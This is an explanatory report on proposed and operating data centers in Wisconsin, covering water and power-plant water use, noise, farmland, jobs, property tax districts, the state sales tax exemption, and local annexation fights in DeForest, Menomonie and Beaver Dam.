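A liquid-cooled data center uses pipes to carry heat away from its servers, then releases that heat outdoors. In an evaporative system, some of the water turns to vapor in cooling towers and leaves the site. A dry system works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air past sealed pipes. Vantage Data Centers' *Cooling Without the Drain* explains that the two systems can have similar loops of pipes, so a developer's promise of "closed-loop" cooling doesn't establish how much water a site will use, which depends on how the loop releases its heat.

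Dry cooling can save a great deal of water. Vantage expects its Port Washington campus to use about 22,000 gallons on a peak day, compared with 5 million for a similar campus with evaporative cooling. The 5 million figure is plausible because, for a 1.3-gigawatt campus, it works out to about 0.6 liters per kilowatt-hour, which falls between two published figures. The electric industry research institute EPRI (2025) uses 0.36 in its example of a typical data center, and Penn State Extension's *Data Centers and Water Use in Pennsylvania* gives 1.63 for the evaporatively cooled sites of Equinix, a large operator.

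Cooling a data center with fans and chillers instead of evaporation saves water on site but uses more electricity. Melissa Scanlan, who directs the Center for Water Policy at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, made this point in The Daily Reporter's *Wisconsin data center boom will demand massive water, energy resources* (2026). The Badger Institute's *Lake Michigan not imperiled by water needs*, which is much friendlier to the industry, makes the same point. If a gas plant supplies the extra electricity, it may evaporate enough water to offset some of the data center's savings.

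Dry cooling probably still saves water overall. If it raised a 1.3-gigawatt campus's electricity use by 10% and gas plants supplied all the extra power, those plants would evaporate about 1.5 million gallons a day, assuming the average rate for gas plants with cooling towers. That is well below the 5 million gallons a day that the campus would avoid using.

### Port Washington, Mount Pleasant and the golf course

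Vantage says the Port Washington campus would use 22,000 gallons of water a day at its peak, for everyday purposes such as restrooms and cleaning. Boardman Clark and others repeat that figure as the campus's daily consumption. Using the peak amount every day would total about 8 million gallons a year, which is therefore an upper limit on annual use. The Badger Institute reported a plan for up to 10,000 gallons a day, or at most 3.7 million a year.

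Vantage compares 22,000 gallons of water a day to the use of 65 homes, which assumes almost 340 gallons per home. *Offsite Water Use of Data Centers* (Richerson, 2025), a Clean Wisconsin analysis, puts the typical resident's use at about 56 gallons a day. At that rate, 22,000 gallons would supply about 390 people, probably more than twice as many as live in 65 homes.

The Mount Pleasant projection comes from the City of Racine, whose utility supplies the site's water. The city released it in September 2025, after environmentalists sued for the records. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Data Centers Could Use 8.4 Million Gallons of Water Per Year* (2025), that total is an upper estimate. The Daily Reporter said it covers three areas of the site. Gigafact's *Is a claim that a massive data center will use only 4* (2026) notes that Microsoft also plans a 15-center expansion, which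 the projection may not fully include.

Published figures for average daily water use at Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data centers range from 8,000 to 23,000 gallons, apparently because they cover different numbers of phases. The Kenosha Area Business Alliance (KABA, 2025) uses 8,000 gallons, which matches Racine's projection for the first phase. A state official quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Doesn’t Fear Review of Its Data Centers by Great Lakes Compact* (2026) gave an average of 15,000 gallons and a hot-day peak of 468,000, both about twice the first-phase figures. Racine's average for all three areas combined is 23,000 gallons.

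Peak demand matters more to a water utility than average demand, because its pumps and pipes have to supply enough water on the hottest days. Racine projects that the campus's demand will peak at 702,000 gallons a day, about 30 times the average. Twelve days at that rate would use as much water as the campus is expected to use in a year. This pattern suggests that part of the campus will use water for cooling in hot weather, even though Microsoft (2026) says its newest designs need none.

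WILL compares Microsoft's 8.4 million gallons with the 25 to 35 million that it says an 18-hole Wisconsin golf course uses each year. WILL names no source for the golf figure, but it is believable, since that much water spread over 100 acres would be 9 to 13 inches deep. KABA says a golf course can use more water in a week than either data center uses in a year, which doesn't fit WILL's numbers. Over a six-month season, 35 million gallons is about 1.3 million a week, less than half of what Microsoft's first phase alone would use in a year.

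| Water use | Average day (gallons) | Peak day (gallons) | Year (gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington campus, on site | Not published | 22,000 | At most 8 million |
| Mount Pleasant, first phase | 7,700 | 234,000 | 2.8 million |
| Mount Pleasant, three areas | 23,000 | 702,000 | 8.4 million |
| 18-hole golf course, according to WILL | Seasonal | Not given | 25–35 million |
| 150-megawatt data center in EPRI's example | 340,000 | Not given | 120 million |
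| Power plants for Port Washington's first phase, if 30% of its power is from gas | 4.4 million | Varies | 1.6 billion |

The golf comparison is fair for water used on site, and may understate the data center's advantage. Microsoft expects to return about 6 million of its 8.4 million gallons to the municipal system, while a golf course loses much of its water to evaporation and plants. However, the comparison leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the data center's electricity.

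### Water used to make the electricity

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory attributes 90% to 93% of a data center's water footprint to electricity generation, The Daily Reporter noted. The share would be higher at a site with dry cooling.

Estimates of this water use differ enormously depending on whether they count water that a power plant *withdraws* or water that it *consumes*. A plant with once-through cooling takes in a huge volume from a lake or river and returns most of it warmer. A plant with cooling towers withdraws far less but evaporates more of it. Richerson gives these averages for gas plants:

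| Cooling at the gas plant | Gallons withdrawn per megawatt-hour | Gallons consumed per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | 650 | 467 |
| Once-through | 23,190 | 170 |
| Pond | 5,950 | 240 |

Clean Wisconsin's widely quoted figure for the Port Washington campus, at least 54 million gallons a day, is the water that power plants would withdraw to supply its electricity. It assumes that the campus reaches its full 3.5 gigawatts, runs at full power all day and gets all its electricity from gas plants with cooling towers. Those plants would consume about 39 million gallons a day and return the rest. "At least" is too strong, because any wind or solar power would lower the total.

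Vantage says in *Port Washington (Lighthouse)* that 70% of the campus's power will come from zero-emission sources, including solar, wind and batteries. If gas supplied the other 30% of a constant 1.3 gigawatts, plants with cooling towers would consume about 4.4 million gallons of water a day at Richerson's average rate, or 1.6 billion a year. That is about 200 times the campus's maximum on-site use, and roughly equal to the use of 50 of WILL's golf courses. Efficient new gas plants can use less than half of Richerson's average, but the total would still be many times the on-site figure.

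Wisconsin Public Radio reported figures for 2024 from Adam Freihoefer of the DNR: the 10 biggest power plants in Wisconsin lost 9.7 billion gallons of water out of roughly 715 billion that they used. Losing another 1.6 billion would raise that loss by about 16 percent. The increase would matter little if the plants drew from Lake Michigan, but it could strain a small river or an aquifer.

The Great Lakes Compact, an agreement among eight states, requires a regional review if a project would cause a water loss of 5 million gallons a day over any 90-day period. Microsoft expects to stay far below that threshold. On-site water loss at the Port Washington campus would also be far below it, and water lost at separate power plants wouldn't ordinarily count toward the campus's total.

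### Wisconsin's falling demand for water

Public water systems in much of Wisconsin have room for new customers. The Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Data Centers May Change Wisconsin's Utility Landscape* (2026) found that utilities had billions of gallons of unused sales capacity, largely because heavy industrial users had left or become more efficient. Racine's annual water sales fell by more than 2.1 billion gallons between 1997 and 2022, over 250 times Microsoft's projected annual use. The drop equals 5.8 million gallons a day, about eight times Microsoft's projected daily peak.

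As with electricity, a new customer could lower other people's water bills by sharing fixed costs. The Policy Forum cautions that bills could rise if a utility has to build new mains and the developer doesn't pay for them. In the Daily Reporter, Nancy Love, an environmental engineer at the University of Michigan, warns that towns can also be left with oversized systems if a large customer leaves, as happened in Flint and Benton Harbor when they lost industry and residents.

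Racine's water sales since 2022 couldn't show how much water Microsoft's data center would use, because it was not yet operating. The Policy Forum nevertheless offered reassurance in its January brief that those sales had grown only 1.9% despite the data center's presence.

Spare capacity in Racine is also weak evidence about places that rely on groundwater. Racine and Port Washington draw from Lake Michigan, while Madison pumps its drinking water from wells. Beginning in 2024, some private wells ran dry near Amazon data centers and a battery plant in New Carlisle, Indiana. Indiana officials ultimately blamed drought, so the case doesn't prove that data centers drain wells, but it is still a reason for a city to study its aquifer before approving a very large user.

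Wisconsin residents may have trouble checking these projections. A data center that buys city water doesn't need its own withdrawal permit, so the state has no separate public record of how much it uses. Microsoft has promised to publish water use for each of its data center regions. Vantage hasn't promised to do so for Port Washington, though it says it could provide site figures where necessary.

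Information about water quality is also incomplete. According to The Daily Reporter, a Microsoft spokesperson would not confirm whether the company's coolant will contain PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that ordinary sewage plants don't remove. The spokesperson did say used coolant would go off site for disposal. Vantage says it won't use PFAS.

### The hum in Mount Pleasant

Most of a data center's constant noise comes from cooling equipment. Dry cooling probably makes the noise harder to control because it depends on moving large amounts of air. Diesel backup generators are louder but normally run only for tests and power failures. The 45 planned for Port Washington have a combined output of 87 megawatts, according to the Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*.

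The best Wisconsin evidence on noise comes from Mount Pleasant, where people north of Microsoft's data center noticed a hum as the company brought equipment online in early 2026. Microsoft's *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) traced the hum to cooling fans running at high speed. Microsoft said the noise was within local limits but had traveled farther than expected. The company slowed the fans in April and reported in June that this had "fully resolved the issue", though it was still working on the noise in July.

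Three residents of neighboring Sturtevant filed a class action against Microsoft in federal court on July 1. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Residents Sue Microsoft Over Noise From New Mount Pleasant Data Center* (2026), the village said it had received no formal complaints since the April changes. Brian Schue, who lives about a mile away, complained about the noise and dust and wants to move. The court has not yet determined how loud the site is or whether it harmed anyone's property.

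Part of the dispute is about how to measure a hum. Noise limits commonly use dBA, a scale that gives less weight to low pitches because people hear them less well. A meter set to dBA takes about 19 decibels off a 100-hertz tone, so a steady hum can bother people at night even when the reading is within the legal limit. The plaintiffs call the noise "infrasound", which strictly means sound too low for most people to hear. An audible hum is better described as low-frequency noise.

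Complaints from other states suggest that Mount Pleasant is not an isolated case. In *Microsoft and xAI data centers face growing complaints from nearby residents*, Udinmwen (2026) counted six data centers facing lawsuits. A Virginia woman told Business Insider (2024) that she could hear a data center more than 3 miles from her home. Noise measurements are scarce. BroBible described a video in which a homeowner's meter read 58 to 63 decibels on a porch near a 30-megawatt data center in Dowagiac, Michigan. That is about as loud as conversation, but the video is weak evidence because the meter's accuracy and settings are unknown.

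### Are distance and walls enough?

Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Madison widened its proposed residential buffer from 300 to 500 feet, which would cut noise at the nearest home by about 4 decibels, a noticeable but modest improvement. A solid wall can cut another 5 to 15 decibels by blocking the direct path, but it works less well on a low hum, whose long sound waves bend over the top.

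The Microsoft data center in Mount Pleasant can serve as a rough test of the 500-foot buffer. *Sturtevant residents file class action suit over Microsoft data center noise* (Redman, 2026) gives its size as 1.2 million square feet, 16 times Madison's proposed maximum of 75,000. With the same equipment per square foot, a building of the maximum size would be equally loud at a quarter of the distance. If Schue could hear the hum a mile away, someone could hear a similar hum about 1,300 feet from the smaller building.

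This calculation ignores wind, terrain and background noise, and city traffic would mask some of the sound. Still, a hum from the equipment may be audible at 500 feet. Walls and distance are probably enough for well-designed equipment, but slower fans and silencers reduce a low tone more effectively because they act at the source. Madison's required noise plans will be most useful if staff check for low-frequency tones as well as overall loudness.

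Construction also disturbs neighbors, and it can last for years on a campus built in phases. Mount Pleasant neighbors described constant dump trucks, blowing dust and lights that shone through closed blinds. Microsoft's contractors may work from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and the company says it runs street sweepers about 10 hours a day. Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported that Port Washington restricted its developer's hours after complaints, allowing work on only one Sunday a month.

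### Farmland and the eastern edge of Madison

Vantage's campus in Port Washington covers 672 acres in what the DNR calls a mostly agricultural area. The company owns 1,644 acres there in total. In Mount Pleasant, Microsoft is converting 1,900 acres of farmland, according to FOX6 News' *Microsoft data center; Milwaukee nonprofit sues Racine over water records*. Other accounts often put the site at 900 acres, and the larger figure probably includes later phases.

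No single property in Madison is known to be large enough for a campus like these, so a developer would have to combine parcels, most likely on the city's eastern edge. According to In Business Madison, planning director Meagan Tuttle said at the city's public information meeting that existing growth patterns and expansion plans left little room for one. A hyperscale campus in Madison would therefore compete for land with planned neighborhoods as well as farms.

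Most of the land on a data center campus has no buildings on it. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists four single-story data centers in Port Washington totaling about 2.6 million square feet. They would cover about 59 acres, less than a tenth of the site. The rest has to hold a 45-acre substation site, other buildings, roads, drainage and open space. Stacking the servers on several floors would save some land, but much less than the floor area suggests.

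Statewide, the loss of farmland is small. The Port Washington, Mount Pleasant and Beaver Dam sites together cover about 3,100 acres, or 0.02% of Wisconsin's nearly 14 million acres of farmland. The loss matters far more to the farmers and neighbors involved, and it is effectively permanent.

Generating power for the campuses may take more land than the campuses themselves. If a 1.3-gigawatt campus got 70% of its electricity from about 2.7 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, half of it solar, the panels would need roughly 9,500 acres, 14 times the area of the Port Washington site. Wind and solar save the water that a gas plant would evaporate, but solar farms use much more land than a gas plant. Transmission lines can also damage natural areas. One proposed route for the Port Washington line would cross a 400-acre forested wetland at the headwaters of Cedar Creek.

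### What a size limit can control

Madison's proposed cap would limit land use more directly than water use or noise. At Port Washington's ratio of building to land, a 75,000-square-foot data center would need about 20 acres, though an urban site could be much smaller. Cooling systems and walls can't restore a field, so the main ways to avoid losing fields are to build less or to reuse developed land.

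A data center's size is a poor guide to its water use. A 75,000-square-foot building drawing 15 megawatts would use about 34,000 gallons a day at the rate in EPRI's example, and about 155,000 at Equinix's evaporative rate. Both figures exceed the peak daily use expected for the entire Port Washington campus. Madison's rules don't require dry cooling, so a small data center in the city could use more water than that much larger campus. Developers can almost eliminate this use through engineering, but the city has to rely on them to choose to do so.

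Noise depends only partly on a data center's size. Ten times as much equipment adds about 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud, but a small data center with badly tuned equipment next to homes can be worse than a large one far from anyone.

WILL recommends reusing industrial sites and praises the Colossus data center in Tennessee, which the AI company xAI built in an abandoned factory. Reusing a factory spares farmland, but old factories are often closer to homes than farm fields are, so the operator may have to spend more to quiet the equipment.

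## Jobs, property taxes and the sales tax exemption

Data centers use land, water and power, and in return Wisconsin gets construction work, a modest number of permanent jobs and more taxable property, but it gives up sales tax revenue. The state bears most of that loss, while local governments receive the property tax.

### Construction work and permanent jobs

| Site | Projected | Counted so far |
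|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant | 2,960 construction jobs at the peak; about 500 permanent jobs by the end of 2026 and 800 in 2028 | More than 3,000 construction workers at the peak; nearly 550 people on site in June 2026 |
| Vantage, Port Washington | 5,000 construction workers in 2027 | Not yet open |
| Meta, Beaver Dam | About 1,000 construction jobs | Not yet open |

Microsoft's first data center has met its job projections. Microsoft (2025) expected about 500 employees and contractors by the end of 2026, and Microsoft (2026) announced nearly 550 in June. Microsoft described them all as full-time employees, but the economists Guo and Seshadri say the number includes contractors. Including contractors may explain why the number is higher than the roughly 375 hires Wisconsin Public Radio had reported a month earlier. Microsoft also credited "nearly 10,000 construction workers",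 which counts everyone who worked on the project over two years, not the number employed at one time.

All these counts come from the company. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, said in WPR's *Local leaders see data centers as revenue boon* that state and local governments don't track how many permanent jobs data centers create or what those jobs pay.

Public employment data cited by Guo and Seshadri show that construction employment in Racine County rose 17.4% between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, compared with 7.1% statewide. Total employment in the county fell slightly. Those figures predate most of the permanent hiring, but 550 permanent jobs would not change the county's economy much.

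The economists cite a forecast that Wisconsin's data center workforce will grow from 360 in 2024 to 1,143 in 2029. Microsoft alone expects 800 people to work in Mount Pleasant by then, so either the forecast is low or the statistics count many of the contractors in other industries. Both figures are small for the money invested. Microsoft planned to spend $3.3 billion in Mount Pleasant by the end of 2026, or about $6 million for each person now working there.

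### How Port Washington's tax district delays the benefit

Wisconsin's property tax covers land and buildings but not movable business equipment such as servers, so a data center's taxable value is much smaller than its cost. The City of Port Washington's *Tax Incremental District No. 5 Project Plan* (2025) puts the cost of the first phase of Vantage's campus at $8 billion or more and the taxable value it would add at $1.14 billion. A second phase would bring the added taxable value to $2.11 billion.

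That is still a lot for a small city. Mayor Ted Neitzke told WPR in 2025 that all the property in Port Washington was worth just over $1 billion, and that a data center could cut residents' property taxes in half. New property can lower everyone's tax rate by spreading local budgets over more taxable value, or it can fund more services, within state limits.

A tax increment district (TID) postpones most of this. The city records the property's value when the district begins (the base value), and the city, county, school district and technical college keep sharing the tax on that amount. Tax on any growth above the base value (the increment) repays the costs of the development. When the district closes, all four share the tax on the property's full value.

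In Port Washington, Vantage pays for the work first and the city pays it back from the increment. The plan lists $458.6 million in costs:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Water and sewer works | $175.5 million |
| Electrical substation | $91 million |
| Interest at 7% | $187.5 million |
| Payments to the neighboring town, fees and administration | $4.6 million |

With both phases finished, the campus would pay about $30.7 million a year into the district from 2033. The city expects to finish repaying Vantage in 2045. After that, at current tax rates, the school district's share of the tax would be $14.8 million a year, the city's $11.5 million, the county's $2.6 million and the technical college's $1.7 million. Schools may gain less than their share, because state aid generally falls as a district's property value per pupil rises.

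Interest accounts for much of the wait. Without it, the same payments would cover the other costs by 2039.

The schedule also leaves little room for error. If the increment were 10% below the projection every year and costs stayed the same, the district would run its full 20 years and still owe Vantage about $14 million. Almost half of the projected value comes from the second phase, which the plan's map labels "Potential Future Development".

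Vantage bears most of that risk. The city owes the company only what the tax increment brings in, and the payments are not city debt. The City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2025) says the city designed the district to shield taxpayers from costs and risk. These terms protect the city from a default, but residents would still wait longer for the added tax base if the campus were worth less than expected.

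Residents would get some of the benefit right away. Vantage paid far more than farm prices for the land, so the city expects a base value of about $120 million, compared with less than $10 million in 2025. At the plan's tax rate of $14.51 per $1,000, the local governments would share about $1.7 million a year.

The delay costs the public nothing if the campus would not have come without the district. State law requires the city to find that it would not have, and the plan says Vantage was considering other sites. Opponents challenged the finding in court in 2026. Excluding interest, the costs the district covers equal about 3% of the first phase's $8 billion investment. That share is small enough to make the finding doubtful, though the city could not have paid for the water and sewer works on its own.

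Port Washington voters have since required a referendum on future districts above $10 million. WPR reported that Beaver Dam's agreement calls for about $10 million in municipal bonds for public works and up to $100 million for development costs, both to be repaid from the project's property tax. The city's development corporation nonetheless said the project would need no city borrowing.

### Is Microsoft's $20 million tax bill real?

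WILL says Microsoft's Racine County campus will bring in almost $20 million a year in property tax, but names no source. The Badger Institute's *Sales tax exemption isn’t a subsidy* puts Microsoft's current bill at about the same amount and calls the company the county's largest taxpayer.

The $20 million figure is fairly plausible. KABA (2025), the Kenosha business alliance, put the campus's assessed value at $1.2 billion, so a $20 million bill would mean a tax rate of about $16.70 per $1,000. At Port Washington's lower rate, the bill would be $17.4 million. The Daily Reporter also reported that Microsoft was on track to become the county's largest taxpayer in 2026.

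Microsoft's property tax bill in Mount Pleasant will probably rise. The village's *2026 Property Assessments Are Available* (2026) says the total value of commercial property grew by more than half in a year, mostly because of Microsoft's construction. Guo and Seshadri report that the company could eventually generate more than $76 million a year for the village. That projection predates a revised plan for the expansion. In October, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported that the new plan has fewer buildings but more than 5.8 million square feet of space.

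But most of the $20 million isn't yet available for schools or services. The Mount Pleasant campus is in a TID that local governments created for Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer whose planned factory never reached the promised scale. They had already borrowed to prepare the site. Microsoft (2026) says its taxes are paying off that debt ahead of schedule, and that schools and emergency services will benefit once the TID closes.

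The village also agreed to return 42% of the tax revenue from Microsoft's first phase, up to $5 million a year. On a $20 million tax bill, the cap would limit the refund to a quarter of the tax. In September 2026, Microsoft decided to redirect that money toward property tax relief, according to *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a village press release published by Urban Milwaukee. In return for the incentive, the company had guaranteed $1.4 billion in property value by 2028. If it falls short, it must pay the village the difference or $15 million, whichever is less.

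### What the sales tax exemption costs

The 2023–25 state budget freed certified data centers from the 5% state sales tax, and from local sales taxes, on most of what they buy. The exemption covers servers, cooling systems, backup generators, building materials and electricity. WEDC's *Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption (DCSTE)* (2026) sets out who qualifies. A company must invest a minimum amount within five years:

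- $150 million in a county with more than 100,000 people.
- $100 million in a county with between 50,000 and 100,000.
- $50 million in a smaller county.

The law sets no limit on the tax savings and no date when they end. It doesn't require companies to create jobs, although WPR cited data showing that 16 of 32 states with data center subsidies had such a requirement. If a company misses its investment target, WEDC revokes the certification and recovers money equal to the sales tax rate multiplied by the amount invested.

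The exemption drew little opposition at first. Wisconsin Watch found that Microsoft, utilities and business groups spent more than 200 hours lobbying for the original bill, and that nobody registered against it. In the Department of Revenue's example, a typical data center costing $215.5 million would save $8.5 million in tax during construction.

The projects turned out to be far larger. In March 2026, the nonpartisan Legislative Fiscal Bureau estimated that the state would forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax on construction between 2024 and 2028, and $369 million a year once the projects were operating. The estimate covers the three hyperscale campuses and a much smaller Epic Systems project in Verona. *Data center tax exemption could give away billions* (2026), a blog post that quotes the bureau's memo, puts the total planned investment in the four projects at $36.9 billion.

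The annual cost is high because operators replace servers every few years and buy electricity continuously. The $369 million equals 1% of the planned investment. At a 5% tax rate, that corresponds to exempt purchases each year worth a fifth of the investment, about what operators would spend if they replaced everything every five years. The cost will fall if companies build less or keep their servers longer.

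Most of the sales tax revenue the state is projected to forgo under the exemption has yet to be lost. The blog post reports $10.8 million in forgone tax for 2024 and at least $12.2 million for 2025. Guo and Seshadri put the total so far at about $70 million, possibly because they counted later purchases. They calculate that the projected annual cost is about 4.7% of state sales tax collections.

### Would the data centers have come anyway?

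Forgone tax is a loss only if the state could have collected it. The exemption cost Wisconsin money if Microsoft would have built in Mount Pleasant anyway. But if the exemption persuaded the company to choose Wisconsin over another state, then without it Wisconsin would have collected neither sales tax nor any other taxes from the project.

Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Watch that the state could not realistically have captured this revenue and that the data centers quite likely would not have come without incentives. Thirty-eight states offer data center tax breaks. Brian Janous, a co-founder of the developer Cloverleaf, told WPR that the industry now expects a sales tax exemption before it invests heavily in a state.

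Janous and Microsoft have an interest in saying so, and the timing of Microsoft's first project is mixed evidence for their claim. In March 2023, about three months before the exemption became law, the Village of Mount Pleasant (2023) announced the company's plan to buy land for a data center campus. But Microsoft supported the exemption and may have expected it to pass. Its first commitment was also only about $1 billion, so the exemption could have mattered more to the $20 billion it now plans.

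Comparisons between states don't settle the question either. Guo and Seshadri show that states with similar exemptions have attracted very different amounts of investment, so an exemption isn't enough to attract data centers, but a state without one might still lose them. They think power is now the tighter constraint, and they cite research suggesting that incentives decide only a minority of business location choices in general.

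The most direct estimates of how much data center construction results from tax exemptions come from other states. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, used national data on data center locations to study Minnesota's exemption. They attributed 50% of the state's data center construction to it in 2013 but only 24% in 2024, as neighboring states offered similar breaks. A 2019 study for Virginia's legislature had assumed a 90% share. The table applies these shares to Wisconsin's $369 million a year.

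| Share of investment due to the exemption | Sales tax Wisconsin would otherwise have collected |
|---|---|
| 90% (Virginia, 2019) | $37 million a year |
| 50% (Minnesota, 2013) | $185 million a year |
| 24% (Minnesota, 2024) | $280 million a year |

To find the net loss, the state would subtract the other taxes it collects from projects that the exemption attracted. Justice and Shepherd found that these taxes didn't make up for the forgone sales tax in Minnesota, where they put the net loss at $53.9 million in 2024. They counted all the forgone sales tax as a loss, including tax on projects that would not have come without the exemption. Removing 24% of the forgone tax to account for those projects reduces the loss to about $37 million. Minnesota's data centers have mostly been smaller than Wisconsin's new campuses, so neither the 24% share nor the loss applies directly to Wisconsin.

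Jason Stein of the Wisconsin Policy Forum told Wisconsin Watch that the state had "good possibilities" of recovering the forgone revenue through income, corporate and utility taxes. In September, Schulz (2026), in *Can Wisconsin Recoup Billions In Data Center Tax Breaks?*, reported on an analysis that also counted property taxes. But property taxes don't replace state revenue, and permanent workers can contribute little. If all 800 workers Microsoft expects in Mount Pleasant earned $100,000 and paid 5% in state income tax, the state would collect $4 million a year. The state would have to recover most of the revenue from construction, suppliers, utilities and corporate profits.

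The Badger Institute defends the exemption on different grounds, arguing that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the equipment businesses use to produce it. Wisconsin already exempts manufacturing machinery. On that view, the state was never entitled to the revenue. Guo and Seshadri accept the principle but object that this exemption helps only companies that WEDC certifies. They would honor existing certifications, stop issuing new ones, and extend the exemption to business equipment generally if the state can afford it.

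Sen. Mark Spreitzer, a Democrat, makes a simpler case for repeal. "If people don't want the thing, stop incentivizing it," he told Kertscher. His argument applies even if the exemption does attract data centers, because the state is then paying for projects that most voters think do more harm than good. If the exemption doesn't attract them, the state is giving up tax revenue for nothing.

The effect of repeal would depend on which projects it covered. Guo and Seshadri estimate that ending only new certifications would save about $48 million a year on projects that companies have proposed but not begun. Repealing the exemption for existing campuses could raise much more, because a company can't easily move a finished building and its power lines. But companies built those campuses expecting the exemption, and in response they could put their next generation of servers in another state.

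### What would a data center be worth on Madison land?

Mayor Rhodes-Conway doubts that a data center would be the best use of scarce city land, and taxable value per acre is one way to test that. The first phase in Port Washington would add $1.14 billion in taxable value on 672 acres, or about $1.7 million an acre. The other rows below are illustrations. Those for data centers use the $400 per square foot that Port Washington's plan assigns to data center buildings, while the housing and office values are round numbers, not Madison assessments.

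| Use of the land | Taxable value per acre |
|---|---|
| Port Washington, first phase | $1.7 million |
| Six houses worth $400,000 each | $2.4 million |
| One-story data center covering half its lot | $8.7 million |
| Three-story office covering a third of its lot, at $200 per square foot | $8.7 million |
| 80 apartments worth $200,000 each | $16 million |
| Three-story data center covering half its lot | $26 million |

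A spread-out campus would be a poor use of Madison land on this measure, but a compact building could match an office or even beat apartments, which fits the mayor's preference for multistory buildings over sprawling one-story ones. Tax value leaves out much of what the city wants from its land. Apartments provide housing, and offices employ more people than data centers do, though residents need schools and other services that a data center doesn't.

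The proposed ordinance would limit data centers in Madison to 75,000 square feet. On the same assumptions, a data center of that size would be worth about $30 million and would pay roughly $435,000 a year in property tax at Port Washington's rate. It might also qualify for the sales tax exemption, for which the minimum investment in Dane County is $150 million. The building and its equipment would cost about $190 million at roughly $2,560 per square foot, the figure for the first phase of the Port Washington project.

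The ordinance would put data centers of that size in industrial and airport districts, where housing is rarely a realistic alternative, so a warehouse or a factory is a fairer comparison. A data center would probably pay more property tax than a warehouse of the same size, but it would usually employ fewer people than a factory.

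## Whether local pauses stop projects or move them

A community that turns away a data center gives up the tax revenue, and its residents may still live near the project if the developer finds a site in a neighboring community. Two Wisconsin proposals that met strong resistance, one near DeForest and one in Menomonie, stalled without a moratorium. DeForest refused to annex the land, and Menomonie's mayor refused to negotiate.

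### How DeForest turned down a $12 billion campus

QTS Data Centers, a Virginia company, wanted to build a data center campus on farmland in the town of Vienna, north of Madison. At a community session that PBS Wisconsin (2025) recorded on November 6, 2025, QTS described a $12 billion investment on about 1,600 acres. It expected to build five data centers on 650 acres in the first three years. It also promised 700 permanent jobs and $50 million in community support. According to Civic Media (2026), the campus would eventually have about 15 buildings, which QTS would lease to other companies.

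The plan depended on annexation, which would move the land from Vienna into the neighboring village of DeForest and give the village control of the land's zoning. Wisconsin Watch's *DeForest staff emails* (2026) shows that an executive at the utility Alliant Energy wrote to the village about annexation on March 5, 2025. Less than two weeks later, the village planner and the developer's representatives were discussing how to annex the land without disclosing the project's details. The public learned of the proposal in October.

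Vienna could object, but the decision about annexation still belonged to the Village of DeForest in November, according to *Town of Vienna rejects $40 million agreement to support data center* (Tomei Olson, 2025). QTS had filed two annexation petitions by then. DeForest planned to reject both in December and consider all the land in a single new petition.

Residents began organizing that fall. Their Facebook group had more than 4,000 members, and they gave hours of testimony at crowded meetings, according to Paul's Newsline (2026), a blog quoting the Wisconsin State Journal. Many were unhappy about losing farmland. *DeForest data center project officially rejected*, from In Business Madison, also mentions environmental concerns and a lack of transparency. On January 27, 2026, the village announced that the project was "not feasible" there, and a week later the board voted unanimously against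 annexation. QTS withdrew its plan.

The village administrator, Bill Chang, said DeForest had trouble negotiating an agreement with QTS that met all the village's goals. Public opposition probably mattered at least as much. In a statement published by Wisconsin Watch (2026), the village said staff had reached their conclusion after talking with the trustees individually, which suggests that the project lacked the votes. Madison's moratorium was only weeks old and did not apply in Vienna or DeForest.

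### How Menomonie's mayor stopped a project

Menomonie, in western Wisconsin, had already annexed land for a data center when the project stalled. Balloonist LLC proposed the $1.6 billion project, which the city announced in July 2025 after more than a year of secrecy. A press release published by Eye on Dunn says the council voted on August 4 to annex 324 acres from the town of Red Cedar and rezone them from agricultural to industrial. All the landowners had petitioned for the annexation, and the city had 120 days to act.

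WPR's *Wisconsin cities regulating data centers as lawmakers consider statewide rules* dates the annexation vote to September, but the press release is closer to the event. Mayor Randy Knaack then put the project on hold by announcing that he would not negotiate any development agreement with Balloonist.

The mayor's refusal did not change the zoning, and a later mayor could have reopened talks. In January 2026 the council largely fixed this by unanimously adopting an ordinance that stopped classifying data centers as warehouses, reversing its 2024 decision. The ordinance also created a data center district within the industrial zone and set height and setback requirements. Matthew Crowe, a council member who had voted for the annexation, supported the restrictions and believed Balloonist would have to apply again. He also wanted rules on noise, light, water and the restoration of abandoned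 sites.

Menomonie therefore stopped one proposal without banning data centers. Another developer could still apply under the new rules, and so could Balloonist.

### How annexation took Meta's site out of a town's control

Meta's campus in Beaver Dam shows how little say a town may have. The land was in the town of Trenton, and Dodge County controlled its zoning. Muenkel (2019) explained in *Future Planning Report*, a consultant's memo about a business park planned there, that zoning authority would pass to Beaver Dam once the city annexed the land. In 2004, long before anyone proposed a data center, Trenton had agreed not to contest annexation of much of the area.

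Wisconsin has a quick annexation procedure for cases where every landowner and every resident voter in the area signs the petition. The state reviews the petition, and the city council can then approve it by a two-thirds vote without public notice. Muenkel expected the process to take one or two months.

Beaver Dam's annexation of 834 acres, where only 10 people lived, took 34 days. The Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Petition ID* (2024) records that the state received a unanimous petition on August 23, 2024, and found the annexation in the public interest. The department's *Ordinance ID* (2024) gives September 26 as the date the annexation took effect, about five months before residents learned of the data center.

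The petition record also lists $16,265 under "5 Year Property Tax." This is probably what the city owed Trenton over five years to replace its lost tax revenue.

A town can get better terms if it negotiates before a city annexes its land. The city of Port Washington and the surrounding town approved on the same day an annexation agreement for 1,900 acres, according to WPR's *Port Washington council OKs annexation deal for data center*. The plan for the city's tax district includes payments to the town.

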